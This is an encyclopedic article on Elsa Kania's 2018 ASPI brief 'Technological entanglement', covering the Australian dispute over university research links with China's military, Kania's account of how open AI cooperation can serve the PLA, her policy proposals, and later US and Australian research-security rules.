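# Elsa Kania's "Technological Entanglement": the 2018 ASPI report on AI cooperation with China

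## Who wrote the report, and what debate it entered

*Technological entanglement* is a policy brief on artificial intelligence (AI) that the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, published on 28 June 2018. Its author, Elsa Kania, is an American analyst of the Chinese military. She uses "entanglement" to mean the many research, business, investment and talent links between the AI sectors of competing countries, above all the United States and China. She argues that both sides gain from these links, and that the Chinese state can use some of them for military purposes or surveillance. The brief came out during a public dispute in Australia over whether its universities were helping China's armed forces. Kania took the brief's central idea from two of her own shorter articles about the United States.

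### Kania and ASPI

In mid-2018 Kania was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. She gave that title when she testified to the US House intelligence committee three weeks after the brief appeared (Kania 2018, *China’s Threat to American Government and Private Sector Research and Innovation Leadership*). She had studied at Harvard and in Beijing, spoke fluent Mandarin, and had worked at the US Department of Defense and the security company FireEye.

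Her reputation on this subject rested largely on a long CNAS study, Kania (2017), *Battlefield Singularity*, which she based on publicly available Chinese-language government plans, media reports, technical papers and articles by military scholars. She found that Chinese strategists expected warfare to move from its present "informatized" form to an "intelligentized" one in which AI would be critical to military power. Some anticipated a point at which combat would become too fast for human thought to keep up, which is the "singularity" of the title. She noted that China's military did not appear to have a formal AI strategy at the time, and warned readers not to assume that its leaders all agreed.

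ASPI is closer to government than CNAS is. The Australian government set it up in 2001, and the Department of Defence still pays part of its costs. ASPI says it also receives money from governments, businesses and civil society groups. The US State Department helped pay for one of its later projects, a tracker of research in critical technologies. ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre, which studies cyber policy in Australia and abroad, published Kania's brief. In an earlier report from the centre, Feakin, Nevill and Hawkins described ASPI as independent and non-partisan. Tobias Feakin had directed the centre before he became Australia's ambassador for cyber affairs.

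Kania had already written for ASPI. *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* (2021), a dated list of her work on the China scholar Andrew Erickson's website, includes several pieces on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and on Chinese hacking that she wrote for ASPI's commentary site, *The Strategist*, in March and April 2018. The list also includes a Fulbright posting with ASPI in Australia and, by 2021, a non-resident fellowship at the cyber centre.

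### Dual-use technology and China's plans

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses, and AI fits that description unusually well. *Artificial intelligence, international competition, and the balance of power* (2018), published in the *Texas National Security Review*, contrasts AI, which people use for shopping, farming and trading stocks, with stealth technology, which has a fundamentally military purpose. Private companies and university departments were doing much of the leading work on AI. If the algorithms that armies want resemble the civilian ones, advances will probably reach armies around the world faster than stealth did. An Oxford thesis, *Dual-use security dilemma and the U.S.-China AI technology race* (2025), later gave the name "dual-use distinguishability" to how easily a state can tell a rival's civilian applications from its military ones. The thesis argues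 that where this is hard, states take competitive measures just to be safe.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, belongs to the Communist Party and runs its own universities and research institutes. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is the important one in the Australian debate. It is known for its Tianhe supercomputers, which were for a time the fastest in the world. NUDT sends students and staff abroad, and its researchers publish in ordinary English-language journals, so a foreign computer scientist can co-write a paper with a serving officer much as they would with anyone else.

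Military-civil fusion is China's national strategy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies. Kania describes it as an effort to build lasting links among the PLA, the defence industry, private companies and universities, so that advances can pass in either direction. In June 2018, for example, a vice president of Tsinghua University, one of China's leading universities, wrote that the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, had entrusted Tsinghua with building a laboratory for military AI. A Tsinghua team also had a project worth more than 100 million yuan, about $15 million, on AI for humans and machines operating together in combat. Kania published a translation of the vice president's article a week after the ASPI brief, and an extract appears in *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf*. The strategy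 was still partly an aspiration. In a research brief of May 2018, Kania wrote that "considerable challenges" stood in the way of deeper fusion between the defence and commercial sectors.

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Its main goal is for China to become the world's "premier" centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). The plan covers basic research, new products and the growth of the industry. AI had figured in Chinese industrial and science plans since 2015, and in March 2017 the government had opened a national deep learning laboratory led by Baidu, the internet search company. In an April 2018 article for ASPI, Kania quoted the State Council's admission that the supply of top AI talent was "far from meeting demand". In *Battlefield Singularity*, she cited LinkedIn data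 showing 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States in early 2017 and 50,000 in China. LinkedIn is an imperfect guide to Chinese employment, but a gap that size helps to explain why foreign training and partners mattered to the Chinese government.

### The quarrel over Australian universities

Clive Hamilton, a professor at Charles Sturt University, and Alex Joske, then at the Australian National University (ANU), started the argument in June 2017 with an article in *The Weekend Australian* claiming that public research money was helping China's military. Elmes (2017) reported one example in the *Times Higher Education* article *Australian university ‘boosting China's military’*. The Australian Research Council, the main public funder, had granted A$400,000 to the University of Adelaide for a project with an institute belonging to the state company that builds aircraft for the PLA's air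 force. The university replied that the project was within the council's rules and that Adelaide kept the intellectual property. The education minister, Simon Birmingham, asked for a briefing.

In October, *The Sydney Morning Herald* published a far more detailed article, *Australian universities are helping China's military surpass the United States*. Hamilton and Joske (2017) traced many of the ties to Lieutenant-General Yang Xuejun, a supercomputer specialist and former NUDT president who now led the PLA's Academy of Military Science. They reported that Xue Jingling, a computing professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), had published over two dozen papers with NUDT's supercomputer experts, and that research council grants of more than A$2.3 million had supported some of the work. Tao Dacheng, an AI researcher who had recently left the University of Technology Sydney (UTS),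 had written 19 papers with NUDT researchers, focusing on computer vision. Neither professor answered their questions. UNSW said that Xue's research met the requirements of Australia's export control law.

Hamilton and Joske's clearest example of joint research leading to military use is a student from NUDT who visited UTS. Tao wrote 11 papers with him on non-negative matrix factorisation, a way of splitting a large table of numbers into smaller ones that reveal its patterns. According to Hamilton and Joske, the student was using the same technique in intelligence projects for the PLA's armaments department. The evidence on many of the other people in the article is thinner, showing only that someone with a PLA affiliation had worked in Australia in a field with military applications. Rory Medcalf, who ran the National Security College at ANU and shared some of Hamilton and Joske's worries,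 cautioned in the same article that most Chinese research partnerships in Australia were legitimate.

James Laurenceson, deputy director of the Australia-China Relations Institute at UTS, replied in the same newspaper on 8 November. Laurenceson (2017) pointed out that the evidence consisted of scientific papers, many of them in leading English-language journals. He asked why military researchers would acquire Australia's most advanced knowledge and then publish it in their second language. He added that nearly every high-tech field has potential military uses, and that nobody had shown that a university had broken the export rules.

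This is a good answer to a charge of theft but a weaker one to concerns about training, because a doctoral student goes home with skills and contacts as well as a publication. Hamilton and Joske had counted at least 14 graduates of the PLA's top technology universities who had studied for doctorates at ANU in a decade.

The dispute reached national radio on 15 December 2017, in an Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) report that the news site The New Daily carried as *Australian universities accused of sharing military technology with China* (2017). Hamilton now spoke of hundreds of research projects linking Australian scientists with senior Chinese military figures, and said there was "no doubt" that the PLA was applying some of the technology. According to The New Daily's text, Peter Jennings saw a "likelihood" that universities were breaking export controls and wanted the Defence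 Department to audit them. The ABC introduced Jennings as a former senior defence official, but he was also the head of ASPI. Six months before ASPI published Kania's brief, its director had therefore taken a side in the argument and criticised the department that part-funds his institute. Joske later became an analyst at ASPI, as Hamilton noted in 2019 in The Conversation's *Australian universities must wake up to the risks*.

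The ABC also reported that Australia's Defence Department relied on universities to assess themselves. Defence officials denied this in an internal briefing, *China and University Research in Australia*. They wrote that a self-assessment tool existed but did not replace the permit required to export a controlled technology. Since January 2015 the department had given about 20 research organisations and universities more than 200 assessments and over 130 permits.

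According to the same briefing, Australia's control list covers military and dual-use items, but deals mainly with physical goods and the ability to make them. Basic research generally falls below the threshold. So does preliminary work that has several potential applications, one of them military, but is not yet directed at any of them. A good deal of academic AI research fits that description. A university could therefore comply fully with the law while its work proved useful to the PLA, and Laurenceson's point that no one had found a breach would still be true. For the same reason, the papers that Hamilton and Joske had collected could not by themselves support Jennings's suspicion of illegality.

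Laurenceson returned to the subject in an opinion piece in *The Australian Financial Review* on 28 February 2018. The article was not a statement by UTS, one of the universities whose Chinese partnerships Hamilton and Joske had attacked. Laurenceson (2018) argued that Australia would suffer if it cut ties that its main ally was expanding, including joint work on AI and supercomputing, which he said Hamilton wanted Australians to give up. Chinese co-authors now appeared on 23 per cent of the science and engineering articles that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues, up from 5 per cent in 2002. Majority American-owned companies had spent US$3.4 billion on research and development in China in 2015, and Google had just announced an AI laboratory there. China's total research output had overtaken that of the United States.

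He also disputed a factual claim. Hamilton and Joske had written that NUDT's international collaborations were heavily concentrated in Australia. Laurenceson looked in Scopus, a large index of scientific articles, and found that researchers in Britain and in Canada had each co-written more papers with NUDT staff than Australians had. These are raw totals, and both countries are larger than Australia, so Australia's share could still be high for its size. But they do make it hard to treat the matter as a peculiarly Australian lapse. His broader argument from American practice has an obvious gap, which is that the Americans might have been making a mistake too. Kania was already writing about that possibility. (Australians have not settled the question since: The Nightly's *US Air Force report reveals Australian universities collaborated with Beijing* mentions the foreign minister's decision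 to cancel several research agreements with Chinese universities.)

### From American companies to Australian universities

Kania first used "entanglement" in a title in December 2017, followed by a question mark, in an article for *China Brief*, a journal of the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. Much of the extract in *The Elsa Kania Bookshelf* concerns investment and corporate laboratories. Investors based in China had put $19 billion into American technology companies through 641 deals between 2012 and mid-2017. American private equity firms had backed ByteDance, the Chinese start-up behind the news app Toutiao. Baidu, Tencent and Huawei were among the Chinese companies setting up AI laboratories and research partnerships in the United States, while Google was opening its own laboratory in China. Two months later, Laurenceson cited Google's laboratory as proof that engagement was sensible.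 Kania saw it as one of many ties that could benefit both countries but that the Chinese state could also exploit for its own plans.

She developed the warning in *Tech entanglement*, a February 2018 essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on global security. The essay mainly addressed American companies. Some had Chinese partners with military connections, and Pentagon officials worried that dual-use technology would leak through those partnerships. Kania's own concern was wider. She warned that the Communist Party might exploit companies that did not know or care what their partners were doing, or that these companies might become complicit in its efforts to modernise the PLA and build a more pervasive system of surveillance. That surveillance could enable or worsen human rights abuses. She wanted American firms to keep the Party's priorities in mind when they did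 business in China, but she did not tell them to leave.

Much of the June brief was therefore already in place by February, including the worries about dual-use technology and surveillance. The largest addition was the discussion of Australia. In *Technological entanglement*, Kania treated Australian universities' cooperation with the PLA and the dealings of American technology firms as instances of one problem. That brought the quarrel between Hamilton and Laurenceson into a wider argument about the balance of power in the Indo-Pacific. It also changed what was at issue, since universities do not have customers and shareholders in the way companies do, and are supposed to publish their findings.

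She called this problem the "dual-use dilemma". The openness that helps make science in democracies productive also lets a rival state put the results to military or repressive use. Laurenceson had offered open publication as evidence that nothing was wrong, but in Kania's account it could contribute to harm even when everyone involved had followed the rules. She also accepted his premise that the cooperation had real advantages, so she asked policymakers to consider how to balance these advantages against the risks.

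## How Kania says open cooperation can serve China's military

Kania's argument is a chain of five claims, and her conclusion needs all of them. In *Technological entanglement* they run roughly like this:

1. AI research and business are open and often collaborative, even between countries that compete.
2. Knowledge, people and technology therefore cross borders, mostly by legal means and sometimes by theft.
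3. The Chinese party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it directs, can draw private companies and universities into its defence plans. It has shown that it intends to, and outsiders find the process hard to see.
4. Some of what crosses the border reaches the PLA or China's surveillance system, which has begun to spread to other countries.
5. The United States, Australia and similar countries lose part of their military and economic advantage, and authoritarian governments become harder to dislodge.

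The dual-use dilemma comes from combining the first claim with the third. Kania thinks governments cannot classify sensitive AI work without losing much, as they can with stealth technology. She also thinks Chinese institutions do not keep their civilian and military work visibly apart, so a foreign university cannot simply turn away the military partners and keep the others. A foreign partner often cannot tell in advance which project will matter. Kania had already used the phrase "dual-use dilemma" that April in Defense One's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), where she wrote that engagement with China may "in some cases merit scrutiny".

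Knowledge also flows from China to the United States, so it isn't obvious why only one side should lose. The brief refers to an "asymmetric advantage" for China. The explanation has to come from its third claim, that a state that can direct its companies will get more military use out of the same shared research. Kania's April article mentions that Google employees had just urged their managers to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse video. The staff of a large Chinese company, by contrast, seem unlikely to do the same in public.

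Kania's most direct evidence of a Chinese company working for the military concerns Baidu. In January 2018, according to a Chinese report that she cited to the House intelligence committee, Baidu and an institute of the China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), a state-owned defence conglomerate, set up a joint laboratory for "intelligent command and control". They planned to apply big data, cloud computing and AI to military command systems. Kania also calls Baidu a national champion, a company that the government supports and gives a role in its technology plans. Baidu's role was to develop self-driving vehicles. It is unclear whether the state pushed Baidu into the laboratory or Baidu simply wanted the business, and Kania gave no results from the laboratory's work. The partners had announced the laboratory openly, so this arrangement at least was easy to see.

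### How money, people and research cross the border

Kania went through each channel in her July testimony to the committee. She was speaking about the United States, and her figures cover computer chips, robotics, biotechnology and quantum physics as well as AI.

Investors based in China put $19 billion into 641 American technology deals, with a focus on AI, robotics and virtual or augmented reality. Kania accepted an assessment that most Chinese venture capital in the United States was private and invested mainly for profit, but she was concerned about government-backed funds. Danhua Capital, for example, began in Silicon Valley in 2013 with backing from a company owned by the Beijing city government. By July 2018 it had made 137 investments, and its co-founder spoke of "narrowing the gap" between Chinese and American technology. A stake in a start-up does not by itself give an investor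 access to the company's designs, but Kania worried that investors, especially those with board seats, learn which technologies are worth buying or stealing later.

Incubators, which give young companies office space, money and introductions, bring their backers closer to the companies' work. Kania counted at least eleven with Chinese ties in Silicon Valley. One, supported by Hangzhou's city government, had reportedly attracted 47 foreign high-tech enterprises to settle there by autumn 2017. She added in a footnote that she had seen no direct evidence of wrongdoing by the incubators and centres she named. She had relied on open sources online, had not visited any of them, and thought their effect so far was probably limited. She also found few details about the activities of an innovation centre that a CETC subsidiary had reportedly opened in Silicon Valley in 2014, and acknowledged that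 it might not have had many.

Technology transfer is clearer in acquisitions, because the buyer owns the technology. In 2017 a little-known company whose chairman was a Chinese steel magnate bought Atop Tech, an American maker of chip-design software, out of bankruptcy. The US committee that screens foreign investment did not examine the sale. The Chinese company Midea bought the German robot maker Kuka the same year. Kania warned that when the US government blocks a purchase, the buyer may look for a similar company in a country with weaker screening. The buyers acquired technology in both cases, but Kania did not trace any of it to the PLA.

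She put more emphasis on people. Shephard Media, a defence news outlet, reported from the ASPI brief that China was offering "strategic scientists" incentives to return or move there, and that Silicon Valley was the centre of the contest for talent. In her testimony, Kania described the Thousand Talents Plan, a state scheme that had recruited more than 7,000 scientists and researchers to China since 2008, some of them part-time. Successful applicants typically got a bonus of 1 million yuan (about $151,000) and could apply for research funding of three to five times that amount. One American professor who had received US military funding for work on animal-like robots later helped lead a laboratory that received funding from the Shenzhen city government.

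It is hard to say how badly China needed such recruits. In the LinkedIn data, the United States had about seventeen or more AI workers for every one in China. But a Chinese report that Kania also cited put the American share of the world's AI talent at 13.9 per cent and China's at 8.9 per cent, a ratio of about three to two. She noted that such estimates vary greatly depending on how people are counted.

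Students from NUDT are the most direct channel to the PLA, because NUDT is itself a military university. Kania found at least two of its doctoral students at American universities in autumn 2017, one of them working on big data. Another NUDT researcher had done postdoctoral work at Stanford before going home to "devote all his energy to the military", in the words of a Chinese military news site. Hamilton and Joske had counted more students, 14 doctoral graduates at a single Australian university, but their count covered ten years and more than one PLA institution. Kania thanked Joske for his research on NUDT's students abroad, so her testimony is not wholly independent support for his work with Hamilton.

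Kania also described the case of Liu Ruopeng, a civilian doctoral student at Duke University who allegedly stole research that the US military had paid for. The research was on metamaterials, artificial materials that bend light and other waves in unusual ways. Liu then founded a research group in China that supports the PLA. She called this "an extreme example" and said it was hard to estimate how many similar incidents there had been.

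Chinese companies also paid for research at American universities. Huawei was spending about $10 million a year at 50 or more of them, including Harvard and Stanford, an average of $200,000 or less each. It also gave $1 million for AI research at the University of California, Berkeley. Kania dated that gift to 2017, but the article she cited appeared in October 2016. She thought such funding might give the companies access to sensitive data or rights over the results, though she gave no example of misuse. She wanted universities to be more open about the terms.

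The second claim also covers hacking. Kania mentioned intrusions at Penn State, the University of Virginia and, that same month, ANU. Hackers don't need a research partnership, so limits on joint research would not have kept them out.

### Nvidia and Sugon

The partnership between Nvidia, the American chip designer, and Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, best tests the fourth claim because separate sources cover each part of the case.

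In June 2015, Nvidia, Sugon and a computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences agreed to work together on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, and to create joint laboratories, according to a Sugon announcement cited by Kania. Sugon also used Nvidia's processors, which are well suited to deep learning, in its computers. TOP500's *Trading Company* page, part of a public ranking of supercomputers, lists a 2016 Sugon system that ran on Nvidia's Tesla K80 chips and belonged to an unnamed business in China.

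The applications Kania described were mainly commercial, such as analysing biomedical data. NVIDIA's case study *曙光 GPU 集群助力天坛医院生命科学探索* gives an example, a Sugon cluster at Tiantan Hospital in Beijing. The hospital wanted to handle genetic, clinical and imaging data from about 10,000 people a year and to develop software to help doctors with diagnosis.

Kania also cited Chinese articles, the earliest from July 2015, about Sugon's role in military-civil fusion and in command systems. In June 2019 the US Commerce Department put Sugon on its Entity List, which bars American companies from exporting controlled goods to listed organisations without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the rule adding Sugon to the list, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), that the company had openly said its supercomputers had military uses and customers. The US government later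 accused Sugon of building supercomputers for the PLA, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia’s China Partners and the PLA*.

The connection between Sugon's partnership with Nvidia and its military work is an inference. Kania wrote that Sugon's military projects were "worth noting" beside its work with Nvidia, but she did not claim to have found a connection. The 2019 rule does not mention Nvidia. To establish a connection, a researcher would need evidence such as a delivery record for a Sugon machine with Nvidia chips at a PLA institute, or the name of an engineer who had worked in the joint laboratory and then on a command system. Either could exist, since a company that builds computers for hospitals and armies probably uses some of the same staff and designs for both.

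Even then it would be unclear how much the partnership gave Sugon beyond what it could buy. In April 2015 the US government banned Nvidia and Intel from selling certain processors to four Chinese supercomputer centres. The partnership began two months later, and Kania observed that the ban did not seem to have curtailed it. Nvidia also announced a similar agreement, including a joint research laboratory, with the cloud computing business of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Engineers at Sugon or Alibaba could have learned a good deal from commercial chips and published papers alone.

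The Commerce Department did not have to settle any of this before it acted, because it can list an organisation if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation poses a significant risk to national security. That standard is reasonable for a precaution, but Sugon's listing is not evidence that anything passed from Nvidia's joint laboratories to the PLA. After the listing, licence applications for exports to Sugon faced a presumption of denial, which affected Nvidia, Intel and the chip maker AMD, according to *U.S. Targets China's Supercomputing Push With New Export Restrictions*, an article carried by the Washington trade association WITA.

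The evidence about NUDT is firmer. The Bureau of Industry and Security had listed it in 2015 for using American processors and circuit boards in supercomputers that officials believed were running simulations of nuclear explosions. NUDT kept obtaining goods under another name and at four other addresses. American technology did reach a military institution, but through purchases, which export licences exist to control, and nothing in the bureau's account suggests that open research had helped.

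Google's dealings with Tsinghua University were at a much earlier stage. In June 2018 Tsinghua opened an Institute for Artificial Intelligence that planned to cooperate with the company. Kania discussed this alongside Tsinghua's laboratory for military AI. The university's commitment to the PLA is clear, since its own vice president had described it. But Kania did not identify any person or project that connected the new institute with the military laboratory, and a large university can keep civilian and military research separate, as many American ones do.

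The most complete case in the testimony, which is in a footnote, covers every step from American military research to Chinese surveillance. Scientists from Duke founded a company, Aqueti, to develop an extremely high-resolution camera. The Pentagon helped pay for the camera, which was meant to give the US Navy long-range surveillance. When the founder struggled to raise money in the United States, he moved the company to China, where it found a large market among the police. Kania's account involves no theft or hidden state direction.

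### What the cases can support

The Aqueti case shows that technology can take such a route, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Kania chose her examples because they had some connection to the Chinese state or military. That makes sense in a warning to Congress, but it means they are not a representative sample of the 641 deals or the 7,000 recruits. To estimate a rate, a researcher would have to choose partnerships without knowing how they turned out and then follow all of them.

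The PLA has little reason to publish the origins of its command software, so a researcher using open sources could easily miss a real transfer. The lack of a documented link between Nvidia's laboratories and a Chinese weapon is therefore weak evidence that there was none. It also shouldn't be treated as a sign that a transfer was concealed.

The fifth claim, that democracies lose their advantage, needs evidence of how much cooperation helps the PLA, as well as how often. Kania gave reasons to think that China could do much of the work alone. Its start-ups had received nearly half of the world's funding for AI start-ups in 2017, and Alibaba planned to put $15 billion into AI, quantum computing and other new technologies. She told the committee that it would be "arrogant, even dangerous" to claim that China can't innovate. The stronger China's own research is, the smaller the share of the PLA's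 progress that can come from foreign partners, and the more those partners stand to gain from cooperating. She was also cautious about the military results. Two weeks before the ASPI brief, in CNAS's *New Frontiers of Chinese Defense Innovation* (2018), she called the course of these technologies uncertain and wrote that China could pioneer new forms of military power "if successful".

### Why she rejects "arms race"

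Kania objects to calling this an AI arms race. She wrote in Defense One that AI is a loose name for many techniques rather than a weapon, and that armies want these techniques for maintenance and logistics as well as combat. Private companies do most of the development. She thought some of the largest effects on security might come from outside the armed forces, such as unrest if automation destroyed enough jobs. The term "arms race" also leaves out cooperation. In an arms race, whatever helps one side hurts the other, but Kania believes both countries gain from much of their shared research.

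Kania objected to the idea of an AI arms race but did not always avoid the language. In July she told Congress that if there was an AI arms race, its main battlefield was talent, then disowned the phrase in a footnote. In another footnote she called talk of a race neither accurate nor constructive "at this point", yet she later urged the United States to win by "sprinting ahead". She was still objecting to the idea in 2020, when Gady (2020), in *Elsa B. Kania on Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition*, introduced an interview with her in *The Diplomat* as covering the "fallacy" of an AI arms race.

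One of Kania's reasons for rejecting the term makes her own argument harder to defend. She wrote in April that because AI development is open and collaborative, most attempts to ban it or limit its spread are infeasible, and she concluded that traditional arms control was unlikely to work. If she is right, ending a particular partnership may only delay the PLA. The case for ending it would then depend on what the PLA can't get from published papers, such as practical experience, private data and advanced chips.

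## Which cooperation Kania would keep and which she would limit

In her July testimony, Kania gave the House intelligence committee a detailed answer to the question of balance she had raised in *Technological entanglement*. She wrote the testimony for American lawmakers, so it can't replace the brief's advice to Australians, but it does show which cooperation she wanted to keep and which she wanted to limit at the time.

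Kania wanted restrictions to be "highly nuanced and targeted", since broad ones would also hurt American research. Her main test was whether a partner had ties to the Chinese military or state. She also considered the subject of the research, but she did not propose closing whole fields, and she rejected nationality as a ground for restricting anyone.

### What she would keep

Kania would keep admitting Chinese students and researchers to the United States. She wanted more of them to stay after they graduated, perhaps with a fast route to citizenship. This fits her view that the United States and China compete above all for talent. A Chinese AI researcher who can't get a visa will probably work for another country's companies instead of settling in California and strengthening American ones.

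Chinese technology companies open research centres in the United States to hire local staff, and she also advised against restricting these centres. She feared that American companies' similar centres in China would end up constrained as well. She was concerned about firms with clear or direct links to the Chinese military or defence industry. Baidu is a hard case because she listed it among the leading companies with centres in the United States or plans for them, but it also had the command-and-control laboratory with CETC.

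Kania would also keep Chinese investment, provided that safeguards limited the investor's access to intellectual property. A fund might, for example, buy a share of a start-up without taking a board seat or seeing its designs. She pointed out that some American start-ups would struggle to raise money without Chinese investors. Aqueti, the camera company that moved to China, had that problem, so turning away Chinese capital doesn't always keep a technology in the United States.

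### What she would limit, and how

Kania wanted stronger visa screening for students from PLA universities and from other Chinese universities closely linked to defence research. Officials would check whether applicants planning to work on sensitive or strategic technologies had "direct and clear connections" to foreign militaries, governments or intelligence services. A doctoral student from NUDT would fail that test. But because most Chinese universities are public, a strict official could use the word "governments" to refuse almost anyone. As a safeguard, she proposed an independent review of the evidence behind visa decisions and of possible bias in them. She didn't say who would carry it out, or whether a rejected student could appeal.

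Kania also asked the government to review research and commercial partnerships that involved strategic technologies and had support from foreign militaries, governments or state-backed companies. Reviewers would weigh the dual-use risks of each partnership separately. She did not say which agency should do the reviews or what findings should end a partnership, so two reviewers could reach different results from the same facts.

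Her proposal on double funding is firmer. It would apply to people who had received US military or government money "at a certain level", which she did not specify. The government might bar them from also taking money from, or working with, the militaries, state-owned companies or national champions of countries that are not US allies. The advantage is that nobody would have to prove that knowledge passed from the US-funded project to the foreign one.

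Export controls require a licence before a company or university sends certain goods or technical knowledge abroad. Investment review lets the government block a foreign purchase. Kania wanted Congress to explore revising both to cover commercial technology with military uses, and to coordinate with allies so that a blocked buyer couldn't go elsewhere. She said in Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* (2018) that China often exploited gaps in American law. Tighter controls could, however, undermine her policy on students, because American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign student as an export. Steve Eisner, who directed export compliance at Stanford, warned in the same article that universities that took on controlled work could deter top foreign students.

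The remaining measures are milder. Officials would show universities and companies case studies of past incidents, and might revive a disbanded FBI advisory board on higher education. The only measure that deals directly with hacking would require laboratories doing sensitive work to meet stricter cyber security standards. Organisations that recruited scientists for the Chinese government or Communist Party would have to register as foreign agents where appropriate. This would let scientists see who was behind an offer without forbidding them to accept it. Kania stressed that action against such recruitment should target the organisations, not the people they approached.

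None of this would improve American research, which Kania thought was the larger task. She asked for sustained public funding of basic research, and for scholarships in computer science, AI and quantum information. China's spending on basic science had doubled from 41.2 billion yuan in 2011 to 82.3 billion (about $12 billion) in 2016, while American government spending was declining. She thought the decline helped explain why universities welcomed money from companies such as Huawei. Public grants would therefore also reduce the need for the partnerships that worried her.

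### Applying her criteria to MIT and iFlytek

MIT's computer science and AI laboratory agreed to a five-year collaboration with iFlytek, a Chinese company known for its voice technology. Kania dated the announcement to June 2017, although the Hoover Institution places the partnership in 2018. The researchers planned to work on computer vision, turning speech into text, and how people interact with computers.

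She raised the agreement with the committee because China's Ministry of Public Security had used iFlytek's technology to collect voice biometrics, the vocal features that identify a speaker. Human Rights Watch had questioned the company but had not yet received an answer. She did not tell MIT to withdraw. The assessment that follows applies her general criteria to the case, but she did not make it herself.

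The agreement would clearly have qualified for review. iFlytek was one of Kania's four national champions, it led a state laboratory, and the government had assigned it to build a national platform for voice technology. AI was also on her list of strategic technologies. Her funding rule might have stopped professors with enough federal funding from taking part. Visa screening would have mattered much less, since she gave no evidence that iFlytek's staff came from the PLA.

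It is harder to say what a reviewer should have decided. Transcribing speech and recognising a speaker are different tasks, but they share many techniques, and engineers can move between them. If MIT published all of its results, the police could read them with or without an agreement. The agreement would matter if it gave iFlytek something more, such as unpublished code, early access to results or training for its engineers. A reviewer would need to see the contract, and would also have to decide whether MIT should help a company that sold to the police even if MIT's work never reached them. Kania's criteria deal mostly with the risk of transfer and give little guidance on whether to help such a company.

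In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put iFlytek on the Entity List over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. MIT ended the agreement in early 2020, before the five years were up. A reviewer in 2018 would have known about the Human Rights Watch complaint but not about the listing, which came a year later.

### Stricter American rules

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, proposed a much broader funding rule, the SAFE Research Act, in 2025. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Moolenaar, 2025) would stop all federal research agencies from funding scientists who are affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or whose collaborators are. According to COGR, an association of American research institutions, the bill would cover the previous five years and count joint research, co-authorship, and advising graduate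 students or postdoctoral researchers.

Kania's funding rule would also make scientists choose, but it is narrower. It would apply only above a certain level of US funding, and she proposed no penalty for past work. Under Moolenaar's bill, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), a scientist who ended a disqualifying tie would remain ineligible for five years unless the tie ended within 90 days of the bill's passage. Two university associations objected that the bill's "enormously broad definitions" would in practice make every university cut ties with many foreign institutions and researchers.

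The House passed the bill, but Congress left it out of the final defence act for fiscal 2026, as AIP and the Association of American Universities (AAU) reported. Supporters were still urging Congress to pass it in 2026. Senators introduced a related bill on 14 May 2026, and it went to committee the same day. Congress Docket's tracker, *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (2026), shows no further progress.

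Congress did keep a narrower rule in the same defence act. According to AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement*, the rule restricts Pentagon money for fundamental research if the person involved receives support from an institution on the "1286 list". This is the Pentagon's list of foreign institutions it accuses of problematic activities. The rule is close to Kania's proposal on double funding, but it uses a published list instead of her general categories.

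Federal agencies have since gone further without the SAFE Research Act. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation, a main funder of American university research, replaced case-by-case approval with a full ban on working with restricted institutions and their employees, according to Quaggin (2026) in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. The Pentagon ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, Peck (2026) reported that October in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. More than 80 collaborations ended as a result, according to *Moolenaar* (2026), a press release from the Select Committee on the CCP. A ban is easier for universities to follow than Kania's individual reviews, but it also ends projects that a review might have cleared.

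### Sorting research by field

In April 2026, the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours restraint in foreign policy, published an alternative, *Community Guidelines for Smart Openness in US Research Collaboration* (Wagner and Simon 2026). Wagner and Simon proposed that scientists sort research by field, according to what kind of harm cooperation might cause and how likely and how serious that harm would be. A field is green if all three risks are low, yellow if at least one is elevated, and red if two or more are high or if the consequences would be catastrophic, however unlikely they are.

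Green fields, such as climate science and pure mathematics, would stay open to everyone. Red work would stay within the United States. In some yellow fields, universities would examine each partner and project, while in others they would work only with allies and register the collaboration. The register would record the field, institutions and general subject, and Wagner and Simon suggested rules to stop investigators from using it for enforcement. They did not specify which countries count as allies. They also wanted Americans to seek out partners in fields where China leads, which will be difficult in yellow fields restricted to allies.

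Wagner and Simon provisionally rated AI red but expected expert panels to divide it, perhaps with theoretical machine learning and language processing in green or yellow, much of computer vision in yellow, and autonomous targeting in red. Until the panels did so, the MIT agreement would be rated red simply because it concerned AI. Afterwards its speech research might well be rated green and need no review, although this was the part closest to the police's voice collection. Kania's criteria would flag the agreement because they start with the partner, iFlytek. The weakness of her approach is that harmless work can come under scrutiny because of a suspect partner, which is the main complaint about Australia's current rules.

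### Where Australia draws the line

Walker-Munro and Young wrote that Australia was once considered a "first mover" because it criminalised foreign interference and university espionage in 2018, but that its research security policy has since languished. They partly blamed academics who would not recognise the risks.

Australia's export law changed slowly. A government review in 2018 found that the law was no longer fit for purpose and dealt inadequately with technologies such as AI. The government had still not implemented the findings when a second review began in 2023, according to *Australia's defense export control regime and critical technologies* (Sanders, 2024). Parliament reformed the Defence Trade Controls Act in 2024, after the AUKUS defence pact with the United States and Britain had required changes to the law. *Collaboration in the Australian Quantum Ecosystem* (Lloyd-Jones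 and Manwaring, 2026) treated the reform as part of the setting for research partnerships.

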